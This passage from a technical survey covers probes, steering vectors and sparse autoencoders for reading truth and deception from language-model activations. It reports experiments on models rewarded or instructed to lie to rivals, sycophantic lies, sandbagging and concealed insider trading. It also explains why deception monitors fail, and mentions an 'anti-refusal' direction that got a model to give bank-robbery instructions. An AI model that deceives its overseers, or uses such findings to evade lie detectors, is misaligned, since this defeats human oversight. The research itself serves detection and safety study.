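| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 54% |

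The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in the first test and 75 per cent in the second, where the probe's AUROC was 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. So even when the models answered as Bob, their activations usually represented the right answer in much the same form as when they answered as Alice.

On the hard questions, the best probe recovered 92 per cent of the gap for the hemispheres and reviews datasets but only 40 per cent for science questions. This percentage is meaningless for the capital cities and authors datasets, because the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes and there was almost no gap to recover.

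Probes on middle layers mostly kept tracking the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues point out that the training data allow both outcomes, because the correct answer and what the model will output are always the same on Alice's prompts. They therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as the best layer's probe. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts.

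Contrast-consistent search rarely switched to Bob's answer but was less accurate overall. It recovered only 15 per cent of the gap when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, although its supposed advantage is that it can train on questions nobody can label.

The team also tested whether unusual answering by the model could be detected without knowing the right answer. They recorded how the probes' outputs varied across layers on Alice's easy questions, then flagged questions with an unusual pattern. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The detectors did worse on the datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that they weren't just detecting Bob's name.

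These models are unusually convenient to study because one name switches the errors on and the training set includes many honest answers. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might never use a process that tracks truth. It could always use one that matches the truth wherever people can check, like the human simulator in the vault example. A probe trained on checkable answers would then have no truthful process to detect. Alice is also always right in these experiments, so they can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what Alice would say. If Alice stood for well-informed human labellers, the difference between the truth and what she would say would be the difference between $C$ and $J$.

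### One probe with two readings

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this ambiguity with a simple game. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for | Score from a truth probe | Score from an answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
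| Ally | 1 | 1 | High | High |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Low | Low |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | High | Low |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | Low | High |

A researcher who trains a probe only on honest cases uses the first two rows. In those rows the secret bit and the required answer are identical, so training a probe for truth is the same calculation as training one for the answer, and it produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Adding more ally trials doesn't help, because the bit and the answer match in those too.

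On rival trials the two readings make opposite predictions. Let $s$ be the probe's score, $x_1$ a random rival trial with a secret bit of 1, and $x_0$ one with a secret bit of 0. If there are no ties, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = P(s(x_1) > s(x_0)), \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = P(s(x_0) > s(x_1)),$$

and the two always add up to 1. (Ties count as half for each, so the sum stays the same.) A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials is therefore also an answer probe with an AUROC of 0.994. A researcher who saw only the first number might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth, or had learned to hide it. But a probe that ranks almost every pair the wrong way round is still responding to something closely related to the truth.

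To find out whether the truth was still present, Jayabahu trained other probes on ally and rival trials together, always using the secret bit as the label. The models answered in letters, and the prompt reassigned the letters for 0 and 1 in each trial, so a probe couldn't succeed just by predicting the next letter. The table gives the AUROC for the secret bit on new rival trials, at the last layer. "Rewarded" models learned the game through reinforcement learning, while the "instructed" model had instructions to deceive rivals.

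| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded, average of three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

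The models in the last two rows didn't learn the game properly. They gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, and probes trained on ally trials mostly tracked the truth. Which reading is right therefore depends on the model and the layer, and the labels don't determine it. Even in the models where the probe reversed at the last layer, probes at earlier layers read the secret bit correctly, which agrees with what Mallen and colleagues found.

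Reversing the probe's sign isn't enough to succeed on both kinds of trial. The secret bit equals the required answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, so no linear probe can compute it from the answer and the speaker alone. (Linear probes for black and white in Othello failed for the same reason.) The activations must therefore contain the secret bit in some more direct form. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second set of probes was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies. A developer who hasn't yet caught a model lying won't have such labels.

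A further experiment tested one model, Llama-3.1-8B, under 14 versions of its instructions. When Jayabahu trained a new probe on the ally trials for each version, the AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe trained once, under a separate version, and then left unchanged scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one version, the new probe scored 0.080 on rival trials and the unchanged one scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both were 100 per cent accurate on new ally trials, so testing them on honest answers would not have shown which to trust.

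### Decodable, believed or used

An AUROC of 1.000 shows that a linear rule can recover the secret bit from the activations. Since the prompt states the bit, the rule may just be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore also had models infer the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. For an inferred bit, probes trained on both kinds of trial did no better than guessing up to layer 16, and then their AUROC rose to 1.000. The delay suggests that these probes were reading the result of a computation. However, none of the models deceived rivals reliably when they had to infer the bit, so the experiment doesn't show that a consistent liar would still represent a truth it had to work out.

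Whether a model believes what a probe reads depends on what counts as belief. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. This definition makes lying measurable and separates it from honest error. But it also counts a popular misconception as a belief if the model always repeats it, so a perfect lie detector would not flag the misconception. Detecting lies in this sense requires finding the model's opinion, which may differ from $C$.

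Whether the model uses the direction a probe finds is a separate question, and testing it takes an intervention, as with the Othello board. In the Gemma model that always deceived rivals, adding the direction that predicted the secret bit perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested. In another Gemma model, which only had instructions to deceive, the direction from ally trials predicted the truth less accurately on rival trials but had more effect on the answers. That effect is ambiguous because Jayabahu added the same vector in every trial, which may simply have pushed the model towards answering "1".

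### A spectrum of truth directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can have both a general direction for truth and directions that work only for particular kinds of statement. A probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of the two. If it fails on other kinds, the model may still have a general direction that the probe didn't find.

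The main tests used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction or by common ethical standards. Probes trained on any one of these five types worked well on the other four. But the probes did little better than guessing on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

One kind of lie was sycophantic. The team asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of the user, who claimed relevant expertise and gave an answer. If the model changed its original answer to agree with the user, the team counted the new answer as a lie. For the other kind, the team first told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user now expected false statements, the team counted false statements as honest and true ones as lies.

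Under that second definition, an AUROC of 0.55 doesn't fit a probe that tracks literal truth, which would rank every pair the wrong way round and score 0. It also doesn't fit a probe that tracks whether a statement was what the user expected, which would score 1.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, which the team takes as evidence for a general truth direction. But to do well on the pretending task, the probe had to score false statements as honest, so it must track something closer to "this statement is appropriate in this conversation" than to truth. Training on this mixture of labels would therefore not help someone who wants to find $C$.

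The geometry of the probes explains which ones transfer. If $w_A$ is a probe trained on one dataset, $w_B$ a probe trained on the dataset used for testing, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the test activations, the team compares the two by

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Disagreements along directions in which the activations barely vary have little effect on it. If two uncorrelated activations have variances of 100 and 1, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) look almost opposed, with an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 per cent. A developer can't use it to predict whether a probe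 will work on unlabelled lies, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled examples of them.

Training a model to be an assistant seems to make it represent sycophantic lies less like other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 after assistant training.

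To show that narrower directions exist too, the team repeatedly trained a probe on all the datasets, projected its direction out, and trained again on what was left. They then did the same for individual datasets. The remaining directions were accurate on their own kind of statement and close to chance on the others. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most of these narrow directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction may help to monitor a model without having much effect on what it says.

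### Changing what the probe learns from

Many deception probes are trained to recognise which instruction a model was given, not whether a statement is true. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one, then supply the same factual statement as its reply in either case. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the text often stopped before the word that made it true or false, as in "The blue whale is the". They wanted the probe to detect an intention to deceive.

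Across 2,000 such probes trained on Gemma-2-9B, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in AUROC, while the factual statements and the layer each accounted for less than 3 per cent. Much of what such a probe identifies therefore depends on how "honest" and "deceptive" are worded in the instructions.

The team then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, gave 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this is an upper bound because the team used the test results to choose. In a dataset of lies told under pressure about facts the model knew, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. Aliasing could produce a score as low as 0.374, but Jayabahu did not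 test whether it did here.

Another response is to restrict the directions a probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on other kinds, including concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. They decomposed the training activations into 100 principal components and looked for a subset on which a probe would transfer to these other kinds.

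| Directions available to the probe | Insider-trading report | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen using labelled test examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The last row shows that a suitable subset exists, with about 15 components on average. Looking at the components that the original probe relied on most did not help find it. For the middle row, a language model read the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the difference, and judged whether it would carry over to other situations. This closed 78 per cent of the gap in one dataset but only 25 per cent in the other. The method needs no labelled lies from the new setting, but it depends on how the language model characterises deception.

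### Deceptive roles and knowing the answer

Another way to restrict a probe is to use personas. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had small Llama models play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which the characters differed most. Probes given only the activations' coordinates along these directions transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes given the full activations, though they sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

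Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the direction between the deceptive and honest characters for a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It failed on lies in which the model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. The AUROC on these lies was 0.148 at one layer. The results improved when the team added characters who deny what they know, along with honest counterparts.

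The improvement came mostly from the wording of the replies. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, and checking whether a reply contained a denial gave an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. The team therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." On these replies, the persona directions at the model's middle layer did no better than randomly chosen directions could.

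For such cases the team built a separate knowledge direction. They took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and added the same scripted denials as the model's replies to both groups. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two groups, so it uses no lies written by the model. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

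The two groups of questions also differed in other ways, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95 per cent of the time. Claude, the AI assistant that had written the questions, later wrote a second set in more closely matched pairs. A text classifier could still tell the two groups in this set apart 86 per cent of the time. A direction built from the second set met all 11 criteria that the team had fixed before evaluating it. At best, the knowledge direction shows only whether the model has an answer, and that answer may be false.

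The sum of the persona and knowledge scores ranked lies better than a standard supervised probe did on all four models, though on one of them both were close to guessing. A monitor also needs a cut-off, and when the cut-off allowed false alarms on only 1 per cent of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors caught more than 47 per cent of the lies on any model.

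## From a verbal description to a direction in the network

Most people who use a language model ask for what they want in ordinary words, without supplying labelled statements or casts of honest and dishonest characters. They assume that the model has learned what "true", "happy" or "brave" means because those words appear so often in its training text. A researcher can also use a word to find a direction in the model's activations, then read or steer along it. In both cases, the word specifies the concept, and its meaning in the model comes from how people have used it.

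### What a text predictor returns

In 2020, John Wentworth argued that asking GPT-3 for something is not a reliable way to get it. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict human writing. Given a request $r$, it produces a text $t$ with a probability close to

$$P(t \mid r),$$

the chance that a human text which begins with $r$ goes on with $t$. A user who asks for X gets X only if people who write such a beginning usually go on to write X.

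Suppose someone types "Here is a complete cure for Alzheimer's disease". Nobody has such a cure, so the human texts that begin this way are advertisements for supplements, exaggerated news stories and fiction. A more powerful predictor would imitate these texts better. Wentworth expected the problem to get worse as models overtook people in some areas, because it is hard to make an imitator of people do things that people can't.

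A cleverer prompt would not solve this. It could open with the letterhead of a university press office, or describe an advanced AI system that shares human values and then ask what the system says. Either prompt changes $r$ but not the formula. Real press releases report discoveries that someone has already made, and texts about perfectly wise AI systems are fiction. The letterhead should still help with anything already known, since press offices are better informed than the average forum. But moving the predictor to a better-informed group of writers only swaps one $J$ for another, in the terms used for the bridges, and the predictor is still predicting what writers would write.

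The same comment thread discussed the phrase "human values". The reader said that a model that has read moral philosophy should have some idea of what the phrase means. Someone else answered that philosophers are confused about it too, and that writers use it too inconsistently to attach it to a single concept. It would be more definite to ask what a committee of famous moral philosophers would endorse. But a system trained to predict the committee's answers learns what the committee would say, which could differ from what is actually good for people.

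Developers train chat models to predict text, and also train them on ratings and on problems where a program can check the answer. A request therefore calls up something closer to "what earned reward after requests like this". When the check is sound, what earned reward can be $C$. Otherwise, it reflects the raters' mistakes as well as those of the people who wrote the training text.

### A test made of common misconceptions

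TruthfulQA (Lin et al., 2021) tests Wentworth's worry fairly directly. Its questions are designed to elicit popular falsehoods. In the multiple-choice version called MC1, the standard procedure takes the model's answer to be the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. If people often write the misconception, a good predictor of text should give it a high probability and so fail the question.

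Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, ran MC1 on three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat and scored the same models in two other ways. First, they asked the model to describe how truthful each answer was, using seven expressions to which they had assigned evenly spaced values from −1 to 1. An answer's score is the average of these values, weighted by the probability the model gave each expression. Second, they read a direction for truthfulness from the activations. The last column gives the range over three sets of examples used to find that direction.

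| Model size | Likeliest answer | Model's description of each answer | Direction for truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

The largest model did worst by the standard procedure and best by the other two. Asking it about truth instead of what comes next almost doubled its score. This supports Wentworth's claim about what prediction returns, but it also supports using verbal descriptions, since a plain question produced most of the improvement in the largest model. The smallest model hardly benefited from the question, although its activations held better information.

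Zou and colleagues conclude that the low standard scores are largely due to dishonesty. They define a truthful model as one that avoids saying what is false, and an honest model as one that says what it believes. They think the models often knew the right answer and gave another. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from a score based on likelihood. A model that gives a misconception a high probability may be correctly predicting that people tend to write it, which isn't the same as asserting it.

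It is also unclear what the direction represents. TruthfulQA can only include misconceptions that somebody has already corrected, usually in print, so a direction for "what reference works say" would do as well on it as a direction for truth. The test can therefore separate truth from popular belief, but not from what well-informed people believe. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so a newer model's high score could partly reflect training on them.

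### Asking about a word and recording the activations

Zou's team call their method for finding a direction linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scans. To find a direction for happiness, for example, the researcher puts a short text into a template that tells the model to consider the amount of happiness in the text and ends with "The amount of happiness is". The researcher records the activations at the last token, where the model is about to fill in an amount. After repeating this with other texts, the researcher subtracts the recorded activations from one another in pairs and takes the first principal component of the differences, which the team call the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 texts were usually enough.

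This method doesn't require anyone to label which texts are happy, because the word "happiness" in the template replaces the labels an ordinary probe needs. Without the template, a text about a water park and one about a funeral differ in subject, length and grammar as well as mood, and the team found that vivid examples alone did not guarantee a usable signal. With the template, the model is about to output an amount of happiness, so its activations should vary most with that amount. On a task about the utility of situations, activations at the word "happiness" itself also worked well in the middle layers.

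But the first principal component is the direction of greatest variation, and the calculation doesn't check that this direction represents the concept. When Farquhar and colleagues ended their prompts with random words, the same kind of analysis picked out those words instead. The texts could also introduce a subtler error. If the people in the happier texts are also richer, and the model associates wealth with happiness, the vector could partly represent wealth.

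For something the model does, such as lying, the team use two prompts with the same instruction and reply, only one of which calls for the behaviour. They subtract one prompt's activations from the other's and reverse the sign of every other difference before looking for the principal component. An invented example shows why the reversal is needed. Let four differences be (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first number tracks honesty. Principal component analysis normally measures variation around the average, which is (3, 0), and only the second number varies around it. Reversing the second and fourth differences gives (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Now only the first number varies, so the principal component is the honesty direction.

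The method still needs some labels, because a principal component has no inherent sign and each layer has its own component. For TruthfulQA, the team used a handful of labelled examples to choose the sign and the layer. In one version, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B wrote both the five examples that produced the direction and the five used to choose its sign and layer. Accuracy was about as high as with questions from a school science benchmark.

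The team see this as an advantage. Texts that nobody has labelled, or that the model has written itself, are free of annotation bias, and they consider avoiding that bias important for extracting knowledge that people lack. Using these texts does rule out labelling mistakes. But the model learned what "truthful" means from text that people wrote. If writers systematically call some false claims truthful, the word may cover those claims as well, which would introduce bias through its meaning instead of through labels.

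A direction that detects a concept well may also be poor at steering the network, as the team warn. The reading vector pushes every input the same way. They got stronger effects from a "contrast vector", which they compute for each input by running it under two opposing prompts and taking the difference between the resulting representations. To test whether a direction is sufficient for some behaviour, they propose removing the concept completely, restoring only that direction, and measuring how much of the behaviour returns. None of these tests checks whether the word used for the concept accurately describes the behaviour.

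They illustrate monitoring with a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and now has to report a grade. Playing the student, the model at first admits to a D−. When the prompt adds that the student can't afford a bad grade, the model claims a B+, and the honesty detector reacts more strongly. This is persuasive, but it is only one example, and results depend heavily on the words used to define dishonesty. In tests by Natarajan and colleagues, the choice of instructions largely determined how well deception probes did.

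### A conspiracy theorist, from prompts to steering

In February 2026, Daniel Beaglehole and three co-workers published a larger test in *Science*. They looked for 512 concepts in several language and vision models, according to the MIT News article *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. The concepts included fears of things such as marriage and buttons, experts, moods such as "detachedly amused", fondness for particular places, and personas such as the mathematician Ada Lovelace.

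One of the concepts was "conspiracy theorist". The researchers began with 100 prompts that clearly relate to conspiracies and 100 that don't, and recorded the activations for each. Whatever separates the two sets of prompts now defines the concept, in place of the original two words. If all the conspiratorial prompts were about governments, "distrusts the government" would fit them just as well.

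The next step is to fit a predictor that tells the two groups apart. An earlier account of the work, by Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, describes the predictor, a recursive feature machine (RFM). It scores new activations by their similarity to the training examples. For two sets of activations that differ by $v$, the distance $d$ and the similarity $s$ are

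$$d = \sqrt{v^\top M v}, \qquad s = e^{-d/L},$$

where $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance and the matrix $M$ sets how much each direction counts towards the distance. At first all directions count equally. After fitting a predictor $f$, the algorithm asks at each of the $n$ training examples which small changes to the activations would alter the prediction most, and averages the answers:

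$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

It then refits $f$ with the new $M$, which gives more weight to directions that affected the prediction, and repeats the process. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final matrix, which is the direction the predictions are most sensitive to.

This can find things that a difference of means can't. Suppose that a concept is present when some activation is 2 or −2 and absent when it is 0. Both groups have an average of zero, so the difference of means is zero too. A predictor that computes $f = x_1^2/4$ sorts them correctly, and its gradient is (1, 0) at 2, (−1, 0) at −2 and (0, 0) at 0. With one example at 2, one at −2 and two at 0, the average is

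$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose top eigenvector is (1, 0), the right direction. Steering along it is another matter. Adding 2 turns 0 into 2 and introduces the concept, but it turns −2 into 0 and removes it. A direction that is excellent for detection may have no consistent "more" end.

To steer, the team compute a concept vector $c_\ell$ for every layer and add it at every position in the text:

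$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \varepsilon\, c_\ell.$$

The strength $\varepsilon$ has to be set separately for each concept and model. The researchers set it for "conspiracy theorist" in one of the largest vision-language models available, then asked the model to explain the origins of the "Blue Marble", the photograph of Earth taken from Apollo 17. The model replied in the tone and from the point of view of a conspiracy theorist.

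MIT News gives that tone and point of view as the sign that the steering worked. Any reader can recognise them, and that seems to be enough for this concept. A conspiracy theorist's tone is more or less whatever people recognise as one, so $C$ and $J$ are nearly the same property. The same is roughly true of boastfulness and enthusiasm about Boston. The two properties differ slightly for Ada Lovelace. A steered model might produce the Lovelace of popular books, which would satisfy most readers but perhaps not a historian. The difference may be large for happiness or truth, the concepts that matter most for safety.

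Some steering results are easy to judge. The researchers found a direction for "anti-refusal", and a model steered along it gave instructions for robbing a bank, which it would normally decline to do. UC San Diego reports that the team could not test closed commercial models such as Claude, but found that newer and larger models were easier to steer. If that finding holds up, verbal descriptions may become a better way to pick out directions as models improve, at least for concepts of this kind.

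### How much the choice of method matters

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) extracts concept vectors in five ways: difference of means, principal components, linear regression, logistic regression and recursive feature machines (RFMs). The difference of means uses examples of the same kind of text with and without an added prefix that contains the description of the concept.

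Beaglehole and colleagues compared several of these at detecting hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. The table gives accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B on a benchmark called HaluEval. For the last column, they reused the directions learned on question answering to detect hallucinations more generally.

| Detector | Question answering | General, with reused directions |
|---|---|---|
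| Asking the model in words | 60.0% | 76.8% |
| Linear artificial tomography | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0% | 78.6% |
| RFM, best layer | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| RFM, all layers combined | 93.8% | 83.7% |

On question answering, trained detectors scored more than 30 points higher than asking GPT-4o in words, which scored 65.2 per cent. Linear and nonlinear detectors did about equally well. Most of the advantage seems to have come from the labels. When the directions had to carry over to another kind of text, the best detector in the table beat asking in words by only about 7 points, and linear regression on the best layer beat it by less than 2.

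So a large part of what the detectors learned was probably particular to the question-answering examples. A word is vaguer than a dataset, but its meaning doesn't depend on the quirks of particular examples. This suggests that the 30-point gap overstates how much better the labels captured "hallucination" as such, although they were still the better specification here, since the word did worse in both columns.

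### From a definition of curiosity to a decision

A model might define a word perfectly and still apply it to the wrong things. Similarly, a person can give a careful definition of "sandwich", then look at a borderline case and decide the definition was wrong. In the GPT-3 discussion, Wentworth took this as a sign that verbal definitions are usually poor descriptions of the concept a person uses. If models are like people in this respect, a direction found from definitions may not be the one that governs a model's choices.

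Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested this for ten values, including curiosity, courage, equality, patriotism and rest. They had GPT-4o write 400 sentences that were strictly relevant to each value and 400 that were not, and explain its understanding of each sentence in up to 80 words. GPT-4o also rated each token in these explanations from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. The team trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the activations of six smaller open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The probes did best in the middle layers.

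The team then applied the probes to stories. In one, children find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, but the word "curiosity" never appears. Each probe, trained only on abstract explanations, scored higher on stories about its value than on stories about other values. The same was true for written reasoning about decisions. All six models showed this pattern, so the probes were unlikely to be just detecting the value's name.

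Zhang and colleagues steered the models to test whether they used these directions. They pushed the activations along a value's direction while a model read about an event, then measured the probability that it would call the event relevant to the value. For decisions, they measured the probability that it would choose the option that fitted the value, such as searching for treasure instead of going home safely. Steering shifted both probabilities but did not change the models' judgements of the abstract explanations, from which the team infer that abstract values act as stable anchors.

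GPT-4o wrote those explanations to be clearly about a value or clearly not, so the models were probably almost certain of their answers before steering, which may also explain why steering had so little effect. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of "relevant", an answer that starts at 50 per cent rises to 73 per cent, while one that starts at 99.75 per cent rises only to 99.91 per cent. For the events, the team excluded cases in which the model's initial judgement was too extreme, which left room for steering to show an effect. An anchor and a near-certain answer would produce much the same result here, and testing ambiguous explanations would help to distinguish them.

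The transfer from explanations to stories and decisions is still fairly strong evidence that these models have more than a definition of each value. It is weaker evidence that their concept of a value matches what people mean by the word, and even weaker evidence that it matches the value itself. The ratings came from GPT-4o. As an external check, the team asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate the stories. Their ratings agreed closely with the probes, but all of these language models learned from human writing.

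### When models write the examples and grade the results

A procedure like this can fail to filter out mistakes that most writers share. For example, Wentworth recalled that people misjudge what affects their happiness, underestimating the harm of a long commute and overestimating that of a crippling injury.

Suppose a researcher asks a language model for 100 descriptions of happy lives and 100 of unhappy ones. The model has learned from its training text what people think makes a life happy, so the happy set includes a family in a large house a long commute from the city, and the unhappy set includes several people in wheelchairs. If a second model rates the descriptions from 0 to 6, it gives the family a 5 and a wheelchair user a 1. The direction that best predicts those ratings tracks people's expectations of how happy each life would be.

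Choosing the layer doesn't correct the mistake. The researcher keeps the layer whose probe best matches the ratings on held-out descriptions, and those ratings contain the same mistake. If one layer did represent how the commuter actually feels, its probe would score lower because it would disagree with the ratings.

The researcher next steers a model by pushing it along the direction, and asks it to plan a good life for someone. It recommends the large house and the long drive. A language model that grades the plan for happiness gives it a high score because it makes the same assumption, and so do three more models from other companies. Human graders would probably approve too. All the experiment's results look excellent and the direction does control the output, but the direction is still $J$.

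Careless ratings would mostly average out, as the randomly mislabelled digits did. Using several models as judges protects against one model's quirks, such as a bias toward long answers. Only a comparison with something other than opinion can expose the mistake that the raters share. For commuting, that might mean records of how people felt during the day. If those records show that people felt better with the small flat than with the long drive, a direction that ranks the long drive higher has failed the test.

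This test applies TruthfulQA's design to happiness, using cases where popular belief and the best evidence disagree. Like TruthfulQA, it can only include mistakes that somebody has already found.

### Where words are good enough

For everyday purposes, there are strong reasons to describe a concept in words. A sentence is easy to write, and people can reuse it with the next model, whereas they have to find a vector again because the new model's activations will be different. Beaglehole and colleagues could steer with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. A model that has learned from a large part of human writing can also draw distinctions that the person making the request never thought to spell out. For example, someone who asks for a birthday party that makes a child happy doesn't have to add that the guests should not be actors.

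Being able to revise the description also helps. In the discussion of GPT-3, Wentworth compared a prompt to a written specification that a programmer implements in one go without asking questions. Software developers generally find that this works badly. His critic replied that this is because programmers are slow and expensive. If a model can write the program at almost no cost, the user can look at the result, change a sentence and run it again.

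That is a good reply for software and for conspiracy theorists, because the user can see what is wrong, but it is much weaker when the result looks right but isn't. A user who rewords the request until the result is satisfying is running another search scored by human judgement, and after enough attempts may find a wording whose faults they can't see.

Some people who worry about advanced AI accept that it will learn a pretty good concept of what we want. They expect that concept to be closer to what we think we want than to what we would want if we were more like the people we wish to be. On this view, the model has learned what the word means, and the problem is that people use the word to mean $J$.

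The critic also suggested keeping several notions of a concept and acting only where they all agree. This is easy to try with directions. A researcher could derive one from "happiness", one from "a life going well" and one from "being glad to be alive", and reject any plan that scores badly on any of them. This should catch plans that score well only because of how one phrase is worded. The long commute would still pass all three, unless one of the directions happened to reflect writing by people who had studied commuting.

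## Sparse autoencoders and activation decoders: listing a network's contents and naming them

With probes, prompts and verbal descriptions, researchers start from a concept and look for it in the network. They can also work in the opposite order, breaking the activations into parts, working out what each part represents, and then checking whether the target concept is among them. Breaking up the activations takes only unlabelled text, so mistaken labels can't affect that step, but somebody still has to name the parts.

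### How a sparse autoencoder works

Principal component analysis can find at most as many directions as the activations have dimensions. In a large model that is a few thousand, but the model presumably represents far more things. According to the superposition hypothesis, it represents them along nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere little with one another as long as only a few are active at once.

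A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, these steps are

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = b_0 + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

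where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The directions $d_i$ form the dictionary, and $f_i(x)$ measures how active feature $i$ is. Training adjusts all the $w$, $b$ and $d$ to minimise the average of

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, penalises feature activity, so most features are zero on most inputs.

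For a small example, take three reports on bridges, with a first activation that tracks the steel and a second that tracks the paint. The dictionary has three entries, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and $b_0$ is zero. The encoder computes

$$f_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2), \quad f_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad f_3 = \text{ReLU}(2.5x_1 + 2.5x_2 - 12.5).$$

| Bridge | Activations | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
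|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, well kept | (4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Sound, paint peeling | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rusted, freshly painted | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Each bridge needs only one active feature, and all three reconstructions are exact. For the well-kept bridge, 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), so with $\lambda = 0.1$ its loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Without the third entry, reconstructing it would take 4 of the first entry and 3 of the second, for a loss of 0.1 × (4 + 3) = 0.7. If many bridges are both sound and well kept, training therefore favours an entry that mixes steel with paint. That entry points the same way as the difference-of-means direction (4, 3), which came from labels, but it arises without labels because the two properties often occur together.

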